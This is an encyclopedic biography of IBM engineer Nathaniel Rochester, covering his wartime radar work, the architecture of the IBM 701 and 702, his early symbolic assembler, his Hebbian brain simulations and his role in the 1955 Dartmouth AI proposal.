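# Nathaniel Rochester: radar engineer, architect of the IBM 701 and early AI researcher

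## From wartime radar to IBM's first experimental computers, 1941–1952

Nathaniel Rochester (14 January 1919 – 8 June 2001) was an American electrical engineer and computer designer. He was the chief architect of the IBM 701, the first large electronic computer IBM put into production, and of the prototype that became the IBM 702, a computer for business records on magnetic tape. He also wrote an early symbolic assembler, a program that lets people write computer instructions with names instead of numbers. In 1955 he proposed the Dartmouth summer study with John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon. Historians usually trace the term "artificial intelligence" to that proposal.

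### Radar and the Whirlwind contract

Rochester was born in Buffalo, New York, and took his degree in electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1941. He immediately joined MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which developed microwave radar for the war. A radar set sends out a short burst of radio waves and times the echo. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, and the signal must reach the target and return, so a timing error of one microsecond shifts the target's measured distance by 150 metres. Radar engineers therefore worked with very short electrical pulses, and with the cathode-ray tubes that displayed the echoes.

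Electronic computers needed much the same circuits as radar. MIT Servomechanisms Laboratory's *Project Whirlwind Summary Report No. 10* (1948) describes a computer that works by pulses lasting a fraction of a microsecond. The pulses pass through flip-flops (pairs of vacuum tubes in which only one tube conducts at a time), gates that respond only when signals coincide, and electron-beam storage tubes. In *Project Whirlwind* (1975), their history of that computer, Redmond and Smith also connect its builders' skill in system design with their experience of electronics and radar. For Rochester, the connection is an inference from his career, but a fairly safe one, because his next employer had him building both radar and computer equipment.

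Accounts differ slightly on how long he stayed at the laboratory. The Library of Congress guide to his papers and the IEEE Computer Society's short biography, *Nathaniel Rochester*, both give 1941 to 1943. Other biographies give three years, perhaps by counting calendar years. SNAC, an online index of archival collections, files the guide's chronology under his namesake, Colonel Nathaniel Rochester, in *Rochester, Nathaniel, 1752-1831*. The engineer has a separate SNAC entry, *Rochester, Nathaniel*, with the right dates.

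In 1943 he moved to Sylvania Electric Products in Boston as a department manager, responsible for designing and building radar sets and other military equipment. He began working on computers there through a subcontract from MIT, which had started developing a flight simulator with Navy money in 1944. By 1947 it had become Whirlwind I, a high-speed digital computer under the engineers Jay Forrester and Robert Everett. That September the project subcontracted Sylvania, at an estimated $319,576.75, to do the final packaging design and build the machine. Rochester's group built the arithmetic element, the part that adds and multiplies.

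Sylvania's engineers built their units of Whirlwind I largely to MIT's design. Everett had already laid out the machine's logic in block diagrams, and Redmond and Smith report that MIT then supplied drawings for some units and detailed specifications for others. MIT also made the first 28-tube accumulator panel for Sylvania to duplicate, and kept the storage tubes in its own laboratory. Tests in the early summer of 1948 showed that one standard tube, the 6AG7, did not last long enough, apparently because silicon in its cathode was blocking the current. Switching to another type meant changing many sockets. According to the *Whirlwind I Computer Log Books*, testing of the complete A-register, one of the units on Sylvania's list, began on 15 December 1948. Rochester had left for IBM in November.

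### Bits, words and stored programs

A flip-flop has two stable states, so it can hold one bit, a binary digit that is either 0 or 1. Computers of this period mostly handled bits in groups of fixed size, called words. A word had 16 bits in Whirlwind and 36 in the IBM 701. Memory holds words in numbered places, and the number of a place is its address. An instruction is also a group of bits, some of which specify an operation, such as addition, while the rest give the address of the number to use.

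On 28 February 1949, three months after he joined IBM, Rochester visited the Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) in Princeton, where a large computer was under construction, and reported to his colleague R. L. Palmer the same day. His memo *The IAS Computer* (1949) describes 40-bit words with two instructions in each. He believed that each instruction had 8 bits for the operation and 12 for the address. Twelve bits can distinguish 2¹² = 4,096 addresses, which set the upper limit on memory. He thought the builders were unlikely to use that much unless a far better means of storage appeared.

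A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data. It can therefore fetch an instruction as fast as it fetches a number, without waiting for a card or tape to be read. Instructions are also stored as numbers, so a program can do arithmetic on them. To add a hundred numbers at consecutive addresses, a programmer can write a single addition instruction and have the program increase the address in that instruction by one after each use.

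The memo also explains how the IAS machine would multiply using three registers, each of which holds one number while the machine works on it. Whirlwind's arithmetic element had the same arrangement. One register holds the multiplicand, a second holds the multiplier, and the third, the accumulator, starts at zero. The circuits add the multiplicand to the accumulator only if the multiplier's rightmost digit is 1. The accumulator and multiplier then shift one place to the right, and the accumulator's last digit moves into the multiplier's vacated leftmost place. After 40 rounds, these two registers together hold the product. With three digits instead of 40, multiplying 5 (101) by 3 (011) takes the pair from 000 011 through 010 101 and 011 110 to 001 111, which is 15. Rochester put the average multiplication time at about 300 microseconds, compared with about 10 for simple operations.

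Memory was the hard part. The IAS group was waiting for the Selectron, a storage tube from the electronics company RCA that then looked able to hold only 256 bits. "RCA still thinks they are just around the corner," Rochester wrote. As an alternative, the group was working on the cathode-ray tube memory that F. C. Williams had developed at the University of Manchester.

A Williams tube resembles an ordinary display tube. The electron beam strikes a spot on the inside of the screen and leaves one of two patterns of charge, representing 0 or 1. To read the bit, the beam returns to the spot, and a metal plate on the outside of the glass picks up a signal that depends on the charge. The memory is fast because the beam can jump directly to any spot. But the charge leaks away in a fraction of a second, so the circuits must keep reading and rewriting every spot. Designers often gave each digit position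 its own tube. Whirlwind, which had storage tubes of MIT's own design, stored the first digit of a number in the first tube of a bank, the second digit in the second, and so on, so that all sixteen digits were available at once (MIT, 1951).

### What IBM had in 1948

IBM hired Rochester as an associate engineer in November 1948, according to a second IEEE Computer Society page, also titled *Nathaniel Rochester*. The guide to his papers lists him as manager of computer engineering from 1948 to 1955, but he must have reached that rank somewhat later than 1948. He worked at the laboratory in Poughkeepsie, New York. IBM's main business was punched-card equipment, and electronics was new to the company. A fortieth-anniversary history of the laboratory counts the 604 Electronic Calculator as Poughkeepsie's first entry in electronic accounting (IBM, 1984).

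The 604 dated from June 1948. According to Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, it was built from pluggable units, each a single vacuum tube packaged with its resistors and capacitors and a handle for pulling it out. An operator programmed the machine by pushing wires into a panel of sockets called a plugboard, which allowed 40 steps at first and later 60. Because the program was a physical pattern of wires, the machine could not alter it.

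Much of what follows depends on *The Architecture of IBM's Early Computers* (Bashe, Buchholz and colleagues, 1981), a technical history that Rochester wrote with four IBM colleagues. They had first-hand knowledge, but also a stake in the story. They judged the Selective Sequence Electronic Calculator (SSEC) to be the first working computer able to treat its own stored instructions exactly like data, modify them and act on the result. Another IBM laboratory, at Endicott, built the SSEC between 1945 and 1947. *The IBM Selective Sequence Electronic Calculator* (Bhattacharya, 1982) dates its dedication to 27 January 1948.

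Whether IBM's Selective Sequence Electronic Calculator (SSEC) was a stored-program computer depends on what counts as storage. IBM built only one. It held 20,000 words on loops of paper tape, which were as wide as a punched card and ran through 66 readers, and another 150 words in electromechanical relays. Its electronic memory held eight words. Each word was a signed number of 19 decimal digits, and a multiplication took 20 milliseconds. The SSEC therefore had the logical capabilities of a stored-program computer but no fast memory large enough to hold a program.

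The Card-Programmed Calculator of 1949 was a more modest machine that far more people could use. According to the Computer History Museum, customers had already been connecting an earlier IBM calculator to their accounting machines, and IBM turned the idea into a product based on the 604. Bashe and colleagues trace the concept to Northrop Aircraft. A 604 did the arithmetic, a card reader read the program from punched cards, an electromechanical memory held 480 digits, and a tabulating machine printed the results. It also needed a sorter, a collator and a cart for moving decks of cards. The machine gave its users practice in large calculations and, Rochester and his co-authors thought, made them want a fully electronic machine.

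### The Test Assembly

In 1949 the Poughkeepsie laboratory began building the Test Assembly, an experimental stored-program computer. A biography printed in IBM's research journal in 1981 and reproduced in Modha (2006), *Nathaniel Rochester III (1919-2001)*, calls Rochester the machine's architect. The engineers saved time by using existing equipment. A standard IBM 604 served as the arithmetic unit, and a second frame of 604-type circuits handled control, taking instructions in order and signaling the other parts to carry them out.

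The new element was the memory, a cathode-ray tube store of 250 words. It was backed by a magnetic drum, a spinning cylinder with a magnetic coating, which held both data and instructions. A drum is slower than a tube because the machine has to wait for the right part of the surface to come round, but it keeps its contents without constant rewriting. A card reader-punch handled input and output. A 604 still did the arithmetic, but its instructions now came from a memory that the machine could write to.

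In 1950 the Test Assembly solved a differential equation. Such an equation gives the rate at which a quantity changes, and a computer works out the quantity itself in small steps. In the simplest method, if the rate of change of *y* is *f*(*x*, *y*) and the step is *h*, then

*y*(next) = *y* + *h* · *f*(*x*, *y*),

and the machine repeats the calculation from each new value until it reaches the end of the range. The arithmetic is dull, but a long run of it exercises the whole machine, since the same instructions have to come out of memory correctly again and again while the numbers change. Bashe and colleagues took the result as proof that these components could make a full stored-program computer. They do not name the equation or say how long the machine ran without error, so the trial is better evidence for the principle than for the reliability of the tubes. IBM went on to use the 250-word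 memory as the prototype for the memories of both the 701 and the 702.

### The Tape Processing Machine and the 702

Late in 1949 the laboratory also started to design a computer for offices, the Tape Processing Machine (TPM), which was to replace decks of punched cards with magnetic tape. The 1981 biography credits Rochester with heading the work on its architecture, meaning the machine as its programmer sees it, and with a patent on its variable word size. Bashe and colleagues acknowledge that the stimulus came largely from a competing machine, the UNIVAC of J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly.

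Fixed-length words suit scientific calculation, where every number can be the same length. Business files are full of names, part numbers and sums of money, which vary in length. With six bits to a character, a 36-bit word holds six characters, so a 13-letter surname takes three words and leaves five places empty. A one-letter code either wastes most of a word or shares it with other items, which the program must separate before use.

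The TPM and the 702 abandoned fixed-length words. An instruction could address any character in memory and process the field that began there, which could be up to 511 characters long. The instruction took one operand from the main memory and the other from the accumulator, a second cathode-ray tube store that could hold a field just as long. Records on tape could also be of any length. Special codes within the data marked where fields and records ended, which restricted the characters that the data could contain. In IBM's later designs, Stretch and System/360, the program specified the length instead.

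Each character carried a seventh bit as a check. The machine set this bit so that the total number of 1s was even. For example, the character 101100 has three 1s, so its check bit is 1. If a single bit flipped on tape or on the way to or from memory, the total became odd and the circuits detected the fault. This parity check does not show which bit is wrong, and it misses two errors in the same character.

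Other features came from punched-card practice. The comparison instruction ordered letters, digits and other symbols as IBM's card collators did, so a company could move its files to tape without re-sorting them. Special instructions inserted commas and decimal points, removed leading zeros, and placed dollar signs and protective asterisks on cheques. On older equipment, operators had done this by wiring plugboards. The designers left plugboards off the 702's card units and printer and had programs do all such editing.

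In 1951, during the Korean War, IBM moved much of the TPM's engineering staff to the Defense Calculator, which became the 701. As a result, the TPM was finished after the 701, even though it had been started first. It ran in 1952, and IBM announced a revised version as the 702 in 1953. The 702 thus came from the earlier project, and it worked in decimal on characters, whereas the 701 worked in binary on fixed-length words. Some short biographies wrongly describe the 702 as a commercial version of the 701.

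The engineers substantially redesigned the machine between prototype and product. The TPM had handled one bit at a time, while the 702 handled all the bits of a character together and went through a field character by character, which proved faster and cheaper. They revised the instruction set but kept much of the TPM's basic architecture, which justifies the mention of the 702's architecture in the citation for Rochester's 1984 Computer Pioneer Award.

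The 702's speed depended on the length of the fields. It added five-digit numbers in 0.25 milliseconds, or about 4,000 additions a second, and multiplied two ten-digit numbers in 3.36 milliseconds. The designers had expected this to be ample for office work, but keeping the tapes, card machines and printer running at full speed took up much of the processor's time, as did sorting and merging large files. By 1954 IBM had announced a successor, the 705, with magnetic cores in place of the tubes and a five-digit addition time of 0.119 milliseconds.

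## The IBM 701 and the symbolic assembler

### Why IBM built the Defense Calculator

When the Korean War began in June 1950, IBM's chief executive, Thomas J. Watson Sr., asked the government how the company could help. According to IBM's history of the 700 series, officials wanted a computer that could finish long military calculations in minutes. James Birkenstock, who managed IBM's Future Demands department, and the scientist Cuthbert Hurd investigated in Washington and recommended a general-purpose scientific machine. The website History of Computer Communications reports that they expected to find customers for thirty of them, at a time when almost everyone else except Eckert and Mauchly was building computers one at a time.

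Birkenstock also wanted IBM to pay for the design so that it would own any patents. The computer scientist Jones (1994) instead describes the plan as a prototype under government contract. Self-funding fits the later history better, since IBM patented the machine and rented it to customers.

The name "Defense Calculator" also helped the project inside IBM. Watson Sr., the chairman, was attached to punched cards and doubted the machine. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on May 21st* cites the name's appeal to his patriotism as a major reason IBM went ahead. His son, Thomas Watson Jr., formed a committee to define the machine's specifications. IBM's *The Selective Sequence Electronic Calculator* lists the intended uses as aircraft design, nuclear development and munitions manufacturing. Customers kept their orders even after the monthly rent rose from an announced $8,000 to $17,600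 for a fully equipped system.

IBM began designing the 701 in February 1951 on the third floor of a tie factory in Poughkeepsie. The team later moved to an abandoned supermarket, where tar leaked from the roof onto the drawings on hot days. Jones says the prototype was fully assembled in April 1952 and the first production machine in December. Los Alamos received the second production machine on 1 April 1953 and had it working within three days. IBM shipped eighteen by June 1954 and then built a nineteenth for the Weather Bureau from spare parts.

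### What the 701 took from the Princeton machine

Bashe and colleagues, including Rochester, wrote that the 701 "clearly owed much" to the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study (IAS), which Rochester had visited in 1949. They also acknowledged Whirlwind and earlier work at the University of Pennsylvania. John von Neumann, the mathematician behind the IAS machine, consulted on the 701.

The 701 closely resembled the Princeton machine. Both worked in binary, handled all the bits of a word at once, packed two single-address instructions into a word, and kept the digits of a word in separate Williams tubes. But IBM was working from the Princeton design, because the machine itself was not yet running. Estrin (1953), in *The Electronic Computer at the Institute for Advanced Study*, dates its operation from June 1952, two months after IBM had assembled its own prototype. The finished IAS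 machine had ten-bit addresses and 1,024 words of memory, whereas in 1949 Rochester had expected twelve-bit addresses.

IBM's biggest improvements on the IAS machine were in input and output. The Princeton computer read 100 IBM cards a minute with twelve words on each, or 20 words a second, and its magnetic drum was still unfinished. Estrin reports that problems run on it took about as much time for input and output as for computation. The 701 read 150 cards a minute with up to 24 words on each, or up to 60 words a second, and its magnetic tapes carried 1,250 words a second. It also had four drums of 2,048 words and a printer that produced 150 lines a minute.

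### A deliberately simple machine

The designers kept the 701's architecture simple so that IBM could design, build and maintain it quickly. They chose binary because fast binary arithmetic needed simpler and cheaper circuits than decimal. Users could still supply decimal numbers, which a program converted to binary. To convert 257, for example, a program can start with 2, multiply by ten and add 5, then multiply by ten again and add 7, doing all the arithmetic in binary. Bashe and colleagues thought IBM might have found it very difficult to introduce a binary computer later if all its early ones had been decimal.

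The 701 used a 36-bit word because of its tape format. IBM recorded six data bits side by side across the tape, so the word length had to be a multiple of six, and each word filled six rows. In a number, one bit gave the sign and the other 35 gave the size, allowing values up to 2³⁵ − 1, or about ten decimal digits.

An instruction took half a word, made up of one sign bit, five bits for the operation and twelve for the address. Addresses referred to half-words, so twelve bits covered 4,096 half-words, or 2,048 full words. The sign bit usually showed whether the instruction referred to a half-word or a full one.

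Five bits can distinguish only 32 operations, but Bashe and colleagues count 33 instructions, and a survey of computers by the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories (BRL, 1961) gives the same number. *Notes on the Logical Design of the IBM 701 Computer* (Mayer, 1952), by Rollin Mayer of the MIT laboratory that had built Whirlwind, includes a list from October 1952 with exactly 32 operations. The list lacks the logical "and" instruction that Jones describes, so IBM probably added it later and used the sign bit to distinguish it from another instruction. Jones counts only 29, apparently by grouping some together.

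The 701 had no floating-point arithmetic, in which each number is stored with its own scale. Its programmers usually treated numbers as fractions between −1 and +1 and kept track of the scale themselves. To multiply 3.5 by 0.25, a programmer might store them as 0.35 and 0.025. The machine would return 0.00875, and the programmer had to remember that this stood for 0.875. Programs could track the scale instead, but every operation then took many instructions.

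The 701 also had no index registers, which change an instruction's address automatically as a program works through a list. Programs had to alter their own instructions instead, and the 701 had a special instruction for replacing just the address part. Subroutines, which are stretches of program that other parts can use, depended on it. When a subroutine ends, the machine has to go back to where it left off, so programs on the 701 wrote that return address into the subroutine each time.

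The 701 also economized by having the processor move every word to and from the tapes, drums and card machines. Tape ran at 75 inches a second with 100 rows of bits to the inch, so a new word arrived every 800 microseconds, enough time for about thirteen additions. The computer waited if the program tried to read the next word too early, but the tape unit usually disconnected itself if the program was too late. Cards were awkward because the machine read them row by row, while each character ran down a column. Jones writes that many programmers spent hours on code to translate between the two.

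The designers left a quarter of the central processor empty so that they could correct mistakes or add features without a new cabinet.

### Choosing the Williams tube

In 1949 RCA was still promising its Selectron storage tube. According to Rochester's interview with Henry Tropp, *Nathaniel Rochester Oral History Excerpt* (Tropp, 1973), IBM evaluated the Selectron seriously. Its engineers went to see the work at Princeton, and Rochester knew the Selectron's inventor, Jan Rajchman. They decided that the Williams tube was "much simpler and could be made to work all right".

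IBM could not find display tubes good enough for a practical memory, so its own physicists made them. The IAS group also switched to Williams tubes, which Estrin calls the main departure from the original plans, but it used a standard commercial tube. Reading one spot repeatedly could spoil its neighbours, so the IAS machine could read a spot only about 30 times before it had to refresh the spots around it.

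According to Mayer, the 701 had 72 tubes that each held 512 bits, for a total of 1,024 words. The designers had made the address longer than this required so that IBM could plug in more memory. Jones writes that in early 1953 IBM instead doubled the capacity of each tube, which increased the memory to 2,048 words. The tubes gave IBM a working memory in time, but Bashe and colleagues called them the 701's most difficult maintenance problem.

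### How fast it was

The 701 worked in cycles of 12 microseconds. An addition took five cycles (60 microseconds) and a multiplication or division took 38 (456 microseconds), so the machine could do about 16,700 additions or 2,200 multiplications a second. IBM's Selective Sequence Electronic Calculator had taken about 44 times as long to multiply. The IAS machine at Princeton added at about the same speed as the 701 (62 microseconds, according to Estrin) but took 720 microseconds for a typical multiplication.

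Two of the five cycles in an addition only refreshed the tubes. A multiplication left the memory free for so long that the tubes needed no extra refreshing during the next twelve instructions, so the machine skipped those cycles. Engineers called the circuit that counted these instructions the "free games" counter. Without the refresh cycles, an addition took 36 microseconds instead of 60, so twelve additions saved 288 microseconds, well over half the time the multiplication took. Mayer warned that IBM had not fully checked his notes, but his 60-microsecond figure for addition agrees with the one from Bashe and colleagues.

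### Rochester and Haddad

Jerrier Haddad also has a strong claim to credit for the 701. According to the IEEE Computer Society profile *Jerrier A. Haddad*, he had "complete technical and executive responsibility" for its development and design, including the supervision of about 200 engineers and technical staff. The same profile says he shared overall responsibility for the engineering program with Rochester, which seems to conflict with "complete".

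According to the IEEE Computer Society's profile of Rochester, he coordinated the engineering planners at Poughkeepsie and worked with planners from IBM's Applied Science Division to turn the proposal into firm specifications, including the arithmetic and logical operations. He also wrote programs for the machine and tested them on paper, which saved time, and led the work on utility programs for customers. Rochester called himself the project's chief architect in the title of a 1983 article, "The 701 Project as Seen by Its Chief Architect".

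An earlier account, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), states that Rochester "and another engineer were jointly responsible for the design" of the 701. The other engineer is almost certainly Haddad.

Gene Amdahl, who later designed the 701's successor, told the historian Norberg (1989) in *An Interview with Gene M. Amdahl* that Rochester was "sort of the intellectual leader" but "wasn't really in charge of any of the projects". Amdahl joined IBM only in June 1952, after the team had finished designing the 701, so he had not seen Rochester and Haddad at work on it, but his description fits the other evidence. Haddad ran the engineering effort, while Rochester led the architecture and programming. "Chief architect" is a fair title for Rochester as long as it does not suggest that he designed the machine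 alone. The patent *Electronic data processing machine*, which grew out of an application that Haddad and others filed in March 1954, names four inventors, including both men. In 1984 the IEEE Computer Society honoured Haddad for the 701 and Rochester for the 702.

### The 700 series and Amdahl's 704

Rochester became engineering manager of the 700 series in 1954. According to the IEEE Computer Society biography, he held that post until 1959, but the August 1955 Dartmouth proposal lists him as manager of information research. He may have held both positions, or the biography may have combined two jobs into one.

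Amdahl reported to Rochester. He first worked at IBM on Rochester's neural simulations, and then Ralph Palmer asked him to add floating-point arithmetic to the 701. He had already designed a floating-point computer at the University of Wisconsin. IBM planned to upgrade customers' 701s on site to the 701A, which would run both the old instructions and the new ones. After about a year, it became clear that the changes were too large to make reliably in the field. Few customers had many programs that used the old instructions, so IBM dropped those instructions and announced a new computer, the 704, in May 1954.

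The 704 had floating-point arithmetic, three index registers and 91 instructions, each of which filled a 36-bit word. Its memory used magnetic cores, small rings that store a bit in the direction of their magnetism without constant refreshing. The memory started at 4,096 words and could grow to 32,768. John Backus, who was planning the programming language FORTRAN, met Amdahl about half a dozen times and influenced a few details. For instance, Amdahl had the index registers count down to zero, but Backus wanted them to count up, so they added an instruction that allowed both.

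Bashe and colleagues write that the additions for the 704 filled the quarter of the processor left empty in the 701. Amdahl remembered a smaller change, about one extra bank of circuit units and perhaps twice as much wiring. In both accounts, the 704 developed from the 701's hardware, though it could not run the 701's programs. IBM eventually sold 123 of the 704s.

### "Symbolic Programming"

On the 701, a programmer working in machine code had to give every instruction and number an address, then refer to it by that address. Rochester's 1953 paper "Symbolic Programming" dealt with this chore. Amdahl recalled that Rochester wanted to write programs with symbolic addresses instead of specific locations, and that he wrote an assembly program that made this possible. Early readers may have struggled with the paper, because the journal's editor had to replace two tables that had left portions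 of the text "meaningless", according to *Correction [to "Symbolic Programming" by N. Rochester]* (1953).

A small example shows the difficulty. It uses the 701's operations, but the symbols and layout are not from Rochester's paper. The program subtracts an order from the stock and stores the result, or stores zero if the result is negative. R ADD clears the accumulator and loads a number into it, SUB subtracts a number from it, and TR+ jumps to another instruction if the accumulator is positive. The middle column shows the same program revised to subtract damaged goods as well.

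| Original | After one insertion | With symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 100: R ADD 106 | 100: R ADD 107 | START: R ADD STOCK |
| 101: SUB 107 | 101: SUB 108 | SUB ORDER |
| | 102: SUB 110 | SUB DAMAGED |
| 102: TR+ 104 | 103: TR+ 105 | TR+ SAVE |
| 103: R ADD 108 | 104: R ADD 109 | R ADD ZERO |
| 104: STORE 106 | 105: STORE 107 | SAVE: STORE STOCK |
| 105: STOP 100 | 106: STOP 100 | STOP START |
| 106: stock | 107: stock | STOCK: stock |
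| 107: order | 108: order | ORDER: order |
| 108: zero | 109: zero | ZERO: zero |
| | 110: damaged goods | DAMAGED: damaged goods |

The new subtraction moves seven entries down one place, so five of the six original instructions need a different address. Missing one can ruin the program. If the jump still pointed to 104, every positive result would lead to the instruction that loads zero, and the stock would always come out as zero. With symbolic addresses, the programmer only has to add the two new lines.

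An assembler can do the renumbering in two passes. In the first, it counts through the lines and makes a table of each symbol's address, such as 100 for START, 105 for SAVE and 107 for STOCK. In the second, it replaces each operation and symbol with its number. TR+ is operation 3, so TR+ SAVE becomes the 18 bits 0 00011 000001101001, which represent a plus sign, the operation 3 and the address 105.

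### Was it the first?

The IEEE biography calls Rochester the "developer of symbolic assembly language programming" and dates this work to 1953. The correction to his paper appeared in March 1953, three months after IBM shipped the first 701, so he had probably done much of the work in 1952. Even so, others had developed symbolic assembly programming before him.

Kathleen Booth, working with Andrew Booth at Birkbeck College in London, described a notation for the instructions of their ARC computer in 1947, and many accounts credit her with the first assembly language. A notation makes programs easier to write but does not translate them. David Wheeler at Cambridge wrote "initial orders" for the EDSAC computer, which began running in May 1949. They read one-letter operation codes and decimal addresses from paper tape and turned them into binary instructions. A second version that year also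 adjusted the addresses in subroutines, so that a programmer could load them at different places in memory. The initial orders were an assembler in any ordinary sense of the word, and they ran more than three years before IBM delivered a 701.

Rochester made a narrower advance by letting programmers refer to places in memory by symbols of their own, to which his program assigned the actual addresses. Maurice Wilkes, who led the Cambridge group, published a similar system of "floating addresses" in 1953. At about the same time, John Carr mentioned "automatic assembly schemes" on Whirlwind in an abstract listed by the programming-language encyclopedia HOPL. The evidence supports calling Rochester's program an early symbolic assembler, and an important one for IBM's customers, but not the first assembler.

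The same method became standard on the 704. In August 1955 future users of the machine founded SHARE to pool their programs, and at the first meeting they agreed they needed a common format for assembly language. They settled on the Symbolic Assembly Program (SAP) by Roy Nutt of United Aircraft, which SHARE distributed from 1956 as the Share Assembly Program. Nutt's program closely resembled an earlier 704 assembler from New York, so its direct model was probably not Rochester's. But United Aircraft had run a 701, for which symbolic programs were available, and Nutt's colleagues would have known the method from that machine. SAP reserved the first six columns of each card for a label, so a full label fitted exactly into one of the 36-bit words that the 704 had inherited from the 701.

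## Brain simulation, the Dartmouth proposal and machine originality

From about 1952, Rochester also used the 701 to try to simulate a network of nerve cells, following a theory that the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb had published in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). He wanted partly to find out how a machine could solve problems in ways its programmer had not specified in advance, and in 1955 he proposed to study that question at Dartmouth.

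### Hebb's cell assembly

A neuron, or nerve cell, sends short electrical pulses along a fibre to junctions called synapses, where they can help fire other neurons. Hebb proposed that if cell A repeatedly takes part in firing cell B, some growth or chemical change makes A better at firing B. Brown (2020), in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, traces this rule to Hebb's 1932 master's thesis, but thinks that Hebb's most important contribution may be the cell assembly, a group of neurons that act as a unit because joint activity has strengthened their connections.

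Suppose a neuron fires when the pulses reaching it within a few milliseconds add up to at least 10, and three other neurons in its group each contribute 4. It takes all three to fire it. If repeated firing raises each contribution to 5, two are enough. When contributions increase like this throughout the group, some of the neurons can set off the rest, and they can keep one another firing after the stimulus has gone. Such a group, called a cell assembly, could stand for a concept, and *Hebb and Cell Assemblies* gives "dog", "cup" and "eat" as examples. Hebb thought that one assembly could set off another, producing a train of ideas.

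Hebb argued for all this in words, so it was uncertain whether neurons following his rules would organize themselves this way. A computer could apply the rules to each neuron in turn and show what happened.

### The Conceptor

Rochester called his simulation the Conceptor. Amdahl worked on it for about his first six months at IBM. He told Norberg that the 701's memory had room for about 1,000 simple neurons.

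The simulated neurons must have been very simple. Even after IBM enlarged the 701's memory to 2,048 words, there were only about two words, or 74 bits, for each of 1,000 neurons, and the program needed some of that space. Identifying one neuron among 1,000 takes ten bits, so a list of ten connections would have needed 100 bits. The group may have kept the connections on the magnetic drums, or given each neuron only a few. Amdahl was also speaking more than thirty years later and may have remembered too high a number of neurons.

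Amdahl soon persuaded Rochester that the model needed something equivalent to forgetting. Under Hebb's rule, connections grow stronger but never weaker, so after enough activity almost any neuron could fire its neighbours, and the network would no longer distinguish one pattern from another. Even with forgetting, Amdahl saw nothing in the results he would call learning. Rochester concluded that he needed a much larger network, and Amdahl thought the model also needed more than one mechanism for learning.

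### Milner's revision and the 1956 paper

Peter Milner, a colleague of Hebb's at McGill University in Montreal, found a different fault. In *The Cell Assembly*, Milner (1957) compared Hebb's network to a nuclear reactor. If each firing neuron triggers one other on average, the total activity stays the same. If the average is 1.1, 100 firing neurons become about 260 after ten rounds. If it is 0.9, they fall to about 35.

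In a reactor, a rise in activity slightly lowers the average, which restores the balance. In Hebb's network, a rise in activity raised the average, because a neuron fires more easily when many others are already sending it pulses. A small increase therefore grew until every neuron was firing as fast as it could. The network had only two stable states, which Milner called "full on" and "full off", and neither could be a cell assembly.

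Milner's remedy was to add inhibitory neurons, which have short fibres and stop their neighbours from firing. If one cell can fire ten others, activity at first grows from 1 to 10 to 100, but the inhibitory cells block more and more of the pulses. When only one pulse in ten succeeds, each cell fires one other on average and the activity levels off. When Hebb was developing his theory, many physiologists doubted that neurons could inhibit one another. According to Brown, Hebb had drawn inhibitory synapses in 1934 but later dropped them.

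Milner also needed a way for one assembly to lead to another. He supposed that active neurons tire, so one group eventually gives way to the next. A neuron that receives pulses without firing stays easier to fire for many seconds, which makes it more likely to join the group that takes over. He admitted that several of these processes were purely hypothetical.

If Milner was right, a larger network alone would not have fixed the Conceptor. Forgetting would not have been enough either, because it weakens connections gradually and the runaway activity could build up in moments.

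Rochester's group knew of Milner's ideas before he published them. Rochester and John Holland, a younger colleague who later became known for genetic algorithms, visited Hebb in Montreal at least six times while they were developing their models. *Tests on a cell assembly theory of the action of the brain*, which they wrote with Lois Haibt and William Duda, appeared in September 1956, two months before the journal received Milner's article. It reported simulations on the 704 that tested Hebb's and Milner's theories.

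This time cell assemblies formed from an unorganized network. The group also demonstrated a plausible mechanism for short-term memory, and showed assemblies growing by taking in neurons and fractionating by losing some. But the assemblies did not yet "act just as the theory requires", and the group proposed further changes to both the theory and the simulation. The results were a clear advance on what Amdahl remembered of the Conceptor. They supported the claim that such rules can produce assemblies, though a simulation could not show that real brains follow them.

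### The 1955 symposium

At the Institute of Radio Engineers' convention in New York in March 1955, Rochester joined a panel on machines that simulate the brain. According to History of Information's *The Design of Machines to Simulate the Behavior of the Human Brain* (2014), the other speakers were Warren McCulloch, Anthony Oettinger and Otto Schmitt. Marvin Minsky, Walter Pitts and John Mauchly were among the invited questioners. McCulloch estimated that the brain ran on twenty-five watts and had 10¹⁰ relays, ten million times the number of neurons Amdahl remembered in the Conceptor. He expected engineers to take a long time to match it.

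Rochester spoke on "Simulation of Brain Action on Computers", and the discussion went on to cell assemblies, creative thinking by machines and what a simulation proves. He used the computer to test theories of the nervous system. This did not require him to believe that brains and computers work alike, and five months later he wrote that their control mechanisms were "clearly very different".

### The Dartmouth proposal

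John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, spent the summer of 1955 at IBM's Poughkeepsie laboratory, where Rochester was head of information research. In *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy (1987) recalled that the job led him to work on artificial intelligence full time, and that the Dartmouth summer study was his own idea and he chose its name. Rochester was one of the study's four proposers and the only one who had designed a computer in commercial production.

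The proposal of 31 August 1955 starts from the conjecture that people can, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. McCarthy and colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 so that ten people could work on this for two months. They listed seven topics, including language, abstraction, self-improvement and networks of neurons, and under the last they mentioned the work of Rochester and Holland. They blamed slow progress mainly on people's inability to write good enough programs, and less on the size of computers. Rochester had earlier blamed the Conceptor's failure on the size of his network, so he may have changed his mind or considered brain simulation a special case.

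The last topic in the Dartmouth proposal was "Randomness and Creativity". The four men suggested that creative thinking might differ from merely competent thinking in having some randomness, guided by intuition. They called this idea attractive but incomplete. The idea closely matches Rochester's own research statement, so he was probably its main source.

### "Originality in Machine Performance"

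Rochester began his statement by complaining that a programmer ordinarily has to supply a rule for every situation that can arise, and that the computer follows the rules "slavishly", even when they slightly contradict one another. He had been working on this problem on and off for about five years.

Rochester took his account of human problem-solving from the British psychologist Kenneth Craik, who had suggested that the brain builds small working models of the world, or "little engines". In Rochester's version, a person first forms abstractions from sensory data. Together with habits and drives, these abstractions define a goal, suggest an action and activate the right model. The model then predicts the action's result, and if the prediction matches the goal, the person acts. For harder problems, the rules may require testing several actions in the model, or allowing for an opponent's replies,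 as in tic-tac-toe.

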